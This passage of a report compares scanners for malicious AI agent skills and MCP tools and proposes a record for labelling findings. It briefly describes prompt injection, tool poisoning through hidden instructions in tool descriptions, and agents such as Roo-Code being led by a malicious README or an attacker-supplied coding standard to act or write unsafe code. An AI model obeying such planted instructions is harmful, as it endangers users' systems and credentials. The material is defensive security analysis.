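| YARA signatures | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' combined system | 68 | 5 |

The number of alerts was a poor indicator of danger. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. Legitimate skills download packages, use access keys and contact websites, all of which general-purpose rules flag as suspicious.

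Cisco's scanner did worse with a language model than without one. This result does not show that model-based review is harmful in general, because the model was small (Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters) and the two versions used different rules to reach a verdict.

The combined system gives a much larger model three kinds of evidence: the skill's text, the matches from static rules, and a record of a sandbox run. In the sandbox, another agent works through the skill's instructions but skips dangerous actions, such as sending credentials, and records what it skipped and why. With the skill's text alone, the system found 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. With the sandbox record added, it found 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding the static matches helped it find five more without any additional false alarms.

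The test probably favours the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench, which accepted a generated skill only if its harmful behaviour appeared in a sandbox. Skills in a registry don't have to meet that condition, and in an earlier study, most unconfirmed candidates contained code that the 60-second runs had not triggered. The researchers also took two-thirds of the harmless skills from a public list without checking them, so a few "false alarms" may have been correct.

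*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, published in June 2026, describes a cheaper way to use a model, in which the model picks out the most relevant passages of a skill and judges those closely. This method found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while a model that read the full text found 81. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods found, so these figures don't show how many malicious skills both missed.

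Scanners used by the same registry can disagree widely. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the results of ClawHub's three scanners: a language model, a static scanner and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 38 per cent of the skills that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990). Of these skills, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 were flagged by all three. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) provides a public dataset of such disagreements.

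The same pattern appeared on Skills.sh, where Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one.

To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang sampled 180 of 276 skills and had two reviewers judge the sample without seeing the scanners' results. The percentages below are estimates for all 276 skills.

| ClawHub scanner | Flags that the reviewers supported | Skills of concern that it flagged | Other skills that it passed |
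|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Static scanner | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24 per cent of the skills that all three scanners passed. But they were asked to flag anything that deserved a person's attention, which is a much broader standard than malware, so VirusTotal's 25 per cent is not its detection rate for malicious skills. The 276 skills were the only ones whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so they may not represent the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang recommend that a registry show each scanner's result, version and scope separately instead of merging them into one badge.

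### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. For example, in a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches 90 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

- It flags 90 of the 100 malicious skills.
- It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless skills.
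- Of the 585 flagged skills, 90 are malicious, or about 15 per cent.

If a share *p* of skills is malicious, and the scanner catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4 per cent.

The rates that Truong-Le and colleagues measured give worse results in the same imaginary registry.

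| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Combined system | 85 | 825 | 9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 91 | 5,445 | 2% |
| YARA signatures | 91 | 8,085 | 1% |

In the original test, 93 per cent of the combined system's flags were correct, because more than half of the test skills were malicious. The estimate of 825 false alarms is also uncertain because it is based on five false alarms among 60 harmless skills, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3 to 18 per cent.

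The share of the example scanner's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. If 12 per cent of skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 71 per cent of the flags would be correct. At the 0.16 per cent confirmed in two other registries, about 3 per cent would be.

Such a scanner is still useful to a registry. Reviewers would have 585 skills to examine instead of 10,000, and only ten malicious ones would remain among the 9,415 that passed. But deleting every flagged skill automatically, or reporting 585 as the number of malicious skills, would be a mistake.

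A second scanner could help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate and only skills flagged by both scanners counted, the two would flag 81 malicious skills and about 25 harmless ones. But the scanners may well make the same mistakes, since both may flag a harmless skill for a legitimate download or access key. Running the flagged skills in a sandbox is more likely to give new information than searching the same text again.

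### What scanners put in one list

Scanners also differ in what they look for. The categories below for the first two scanners come from *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, and those for the third come from a comparison by AppSec Santa (2026).

| Scanner | Categories |
|---|---|
| mcp-scan | Prompt injection, tool poisoning, tools that change after approval, unsafe cross-origin settings |
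| MCP-Shield | Tool poisoning, hidden instructions, covert data theft, tool shadowing |
| mcp-audit | Weak authentication on remote servers, project settings that start programs, lookalike names, dangerous flows between tools |

Tool poisoning means putting hostile instructions in a tool's description, and tool shadowing means interfering with another tool, for instance by using its name. mcp-scan's list combines attacks on the model with an unsafe setting, and these need different fixes. MCP-Shield's categories overlap. A poisoned description usually contains hidden instructions, and those instructions may be meant to steal data covertly, so one hostile sentence could count three times.

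None of these lists includes code injection or unsafe deserialisation, so a clean result from all three scanners would not show whether code has a flaw like the one in the maths chain. Scanners that read source code do look for such flaws, but some list a dangerous `eval` call alongside hard-coded passwords and obfuscated content, even though the call may be an honest mistake and the obfuscated content may be a deliberately hidden payload.

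Scanners also flag harmless changes. When AppSec Santa ran mcp-scan on 33 servers, 33 of the 37 findings were changes in tool definitions, most of them harmless. Reporting these changes helps users who want to re-approve each one, but counting them as vulnerabilities would be misleading.

Official records can also put different threats under one label. Of the 12 CVE records that resulted from AgentLens's findings, six are labeled "code injection". One of the six concerns MetaGPT, which ran Python modules from a project folder without a sandbox. Another concerns Roo-Code, which followed malicious instructions in a README file. MetaGPT's developers have to change how the program loads code, whereas Roo-Code's have to limit what the agent may do after reading untrusted text.

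### A record for labelling findings

A short record with separate fields would keep these differences visible. The one below combines material from the sources, and no standards body has adopted it.

- **Kind of finding:** a coding weakness, malicious content, an unsafe setting or model manipulation. The last applies when an attacker misleads the model and there is no faulty code, setting or package to replace.
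- **CWE root cause:** the mistake that someone has to correct, if there is one.
- **Model's role:** required, optional or none.
- **Entry point:** where the attacker's data or code comes in.
- **Sink:** the operation where it does harm.
- **OWASP risk tag:** the broader risk, for use in design reviews and summaries.
- **Evidence:** how anyone knows that the finding is real.

The fields for the entry point, the sink and the model's role follow the method of Ma and colleagues, who identified what the attacker controlled, traced it to the vulnerable operation, and then decided whether the model had to act. A product's name can easily lead readers to overestimate the model's role. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities in model-related software, of which only 11 needed the model.

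Shifat and colleagues recommend using CWE and OWASP labels together. Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. A candidate is a plausible path through the code, a reported finding adds a proposed test and its expected effect, and a confirmed finding is an effect that a person has reproduced.

The OWASP tags here come from its list for agents.

| Field | LangChain's maths chain | LangGraph chain | ClawHub skill with a reverse shell |
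|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of finding | Coding weakness | Coding weakness | Malicious content |
| CWE root cause | CWE-94, code injection | CWE-89, SQL injection, leading to CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation | CWE-506, embedded malicious code |
| Model's role | Required | None | Optional |
| Entry point | A user's question | The name of a label in a search filter | A skill installed from the registry |
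| Sink | Python's `exec` function | The checkpoint loader, reached through a database query | A command interpreter that runs a downloaded script |
| OWASP risk tag | Unexpected Code Execution | Unexpected Code Execution | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Evidence | NVIDIA's working demonstration | Porat's published attack and the maintainers' fixes | Koi's analysis of the code |

The first two columns have the same kind of finding and the same OWASP tag, but the model's role shows that a prompt filter could not have protected LangGraph. In the third column, the kind of finding means that an operator should remove the skill instead of waiting for a fix. The model's role here is "optional" because an agent normally starts the search function, but a person who ran the same code directly would also open the reverse shell.

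A scanner should fill in only the fields for which it has evidence. A static scanner can usually identify the sink and a likely CWE number, but it may be unable to determine whether a model supplies the data. In that case it should enter "unknown", because "none" would wrongly indicate that the model plays no part. Sandbox results need similar care in the evidence field. If the agent in the sandbox states that it refused to send credentials, Truong-Le and colleagues count this as evidence against the skill only if they can trace the request to the skill's own files. They give more weight to behaviour they observed directly.

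### Inconsistent labels and double counting

Seven fields could produce more disagreement, since people already disagree about a single CWE label. For example, two CVE records from AgentLens describe an attacker-supplied coding standard that leads an agent to write unsafe database code. The Aider record (CVE-2026-10176) is labeled SQL injection, while the MetaGPT record (CVE-2026-19060) is labeled code injection.

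The extra fields would make that inconsistency easier to notice. The two records look unrelated with only CWE labels, but the extra fields would show that the cases match, since both would list project guidance as the entry point and the model's role as required.

The sink is a more reliable field than the OWASP tag because it is a particular operation in the code, which a second person can look up, while the tag needs more judgement. In the study by Shifat and colleagues, two researchers agreed fairly well on these tags, but they worked from written guidelines. Busy maintainers and automated scanners would probably agree less often. The tag can also be too broad to help with repairs. In the same sample, the supply chain category appeared with 37 different CWE numbers. A project with time for only a few fields could leave out the OWASP tag and lose little that a developer needs.

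People double count when they add up labels instead of findings. The LangGraph chain is one attack that uses two flaws, and it has two CVE numbers and two CWE labels. It should add two to a count of defects and one to a count of attacks. Each defect therefore needs its own identifier, and defects that an attacker uses together should be linked. Totals for different OWASP tags should never be added, because one finding can have several tags.

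Repeated reports inflate totals too. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers. Zha and colleagues grouped reports with the same code version, final tool and type of problem, which left 25,511 groups. For attacks that combine several tools, 8,422 reports became 6,848 groups, a drop of 19 per cent. The researchers still could not say how many separate defects these groups represent, since one faulty function may cause several of them. Recording the exact sink in each report would allow reports to be matched more closely.

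A registry or advisory database could test the record before adopting it. Two people would separately label the same hundred findings, and the organisation would publish how often they agreed on each field. Any field on which they often disagreed would need to be defined more clearly or removed.
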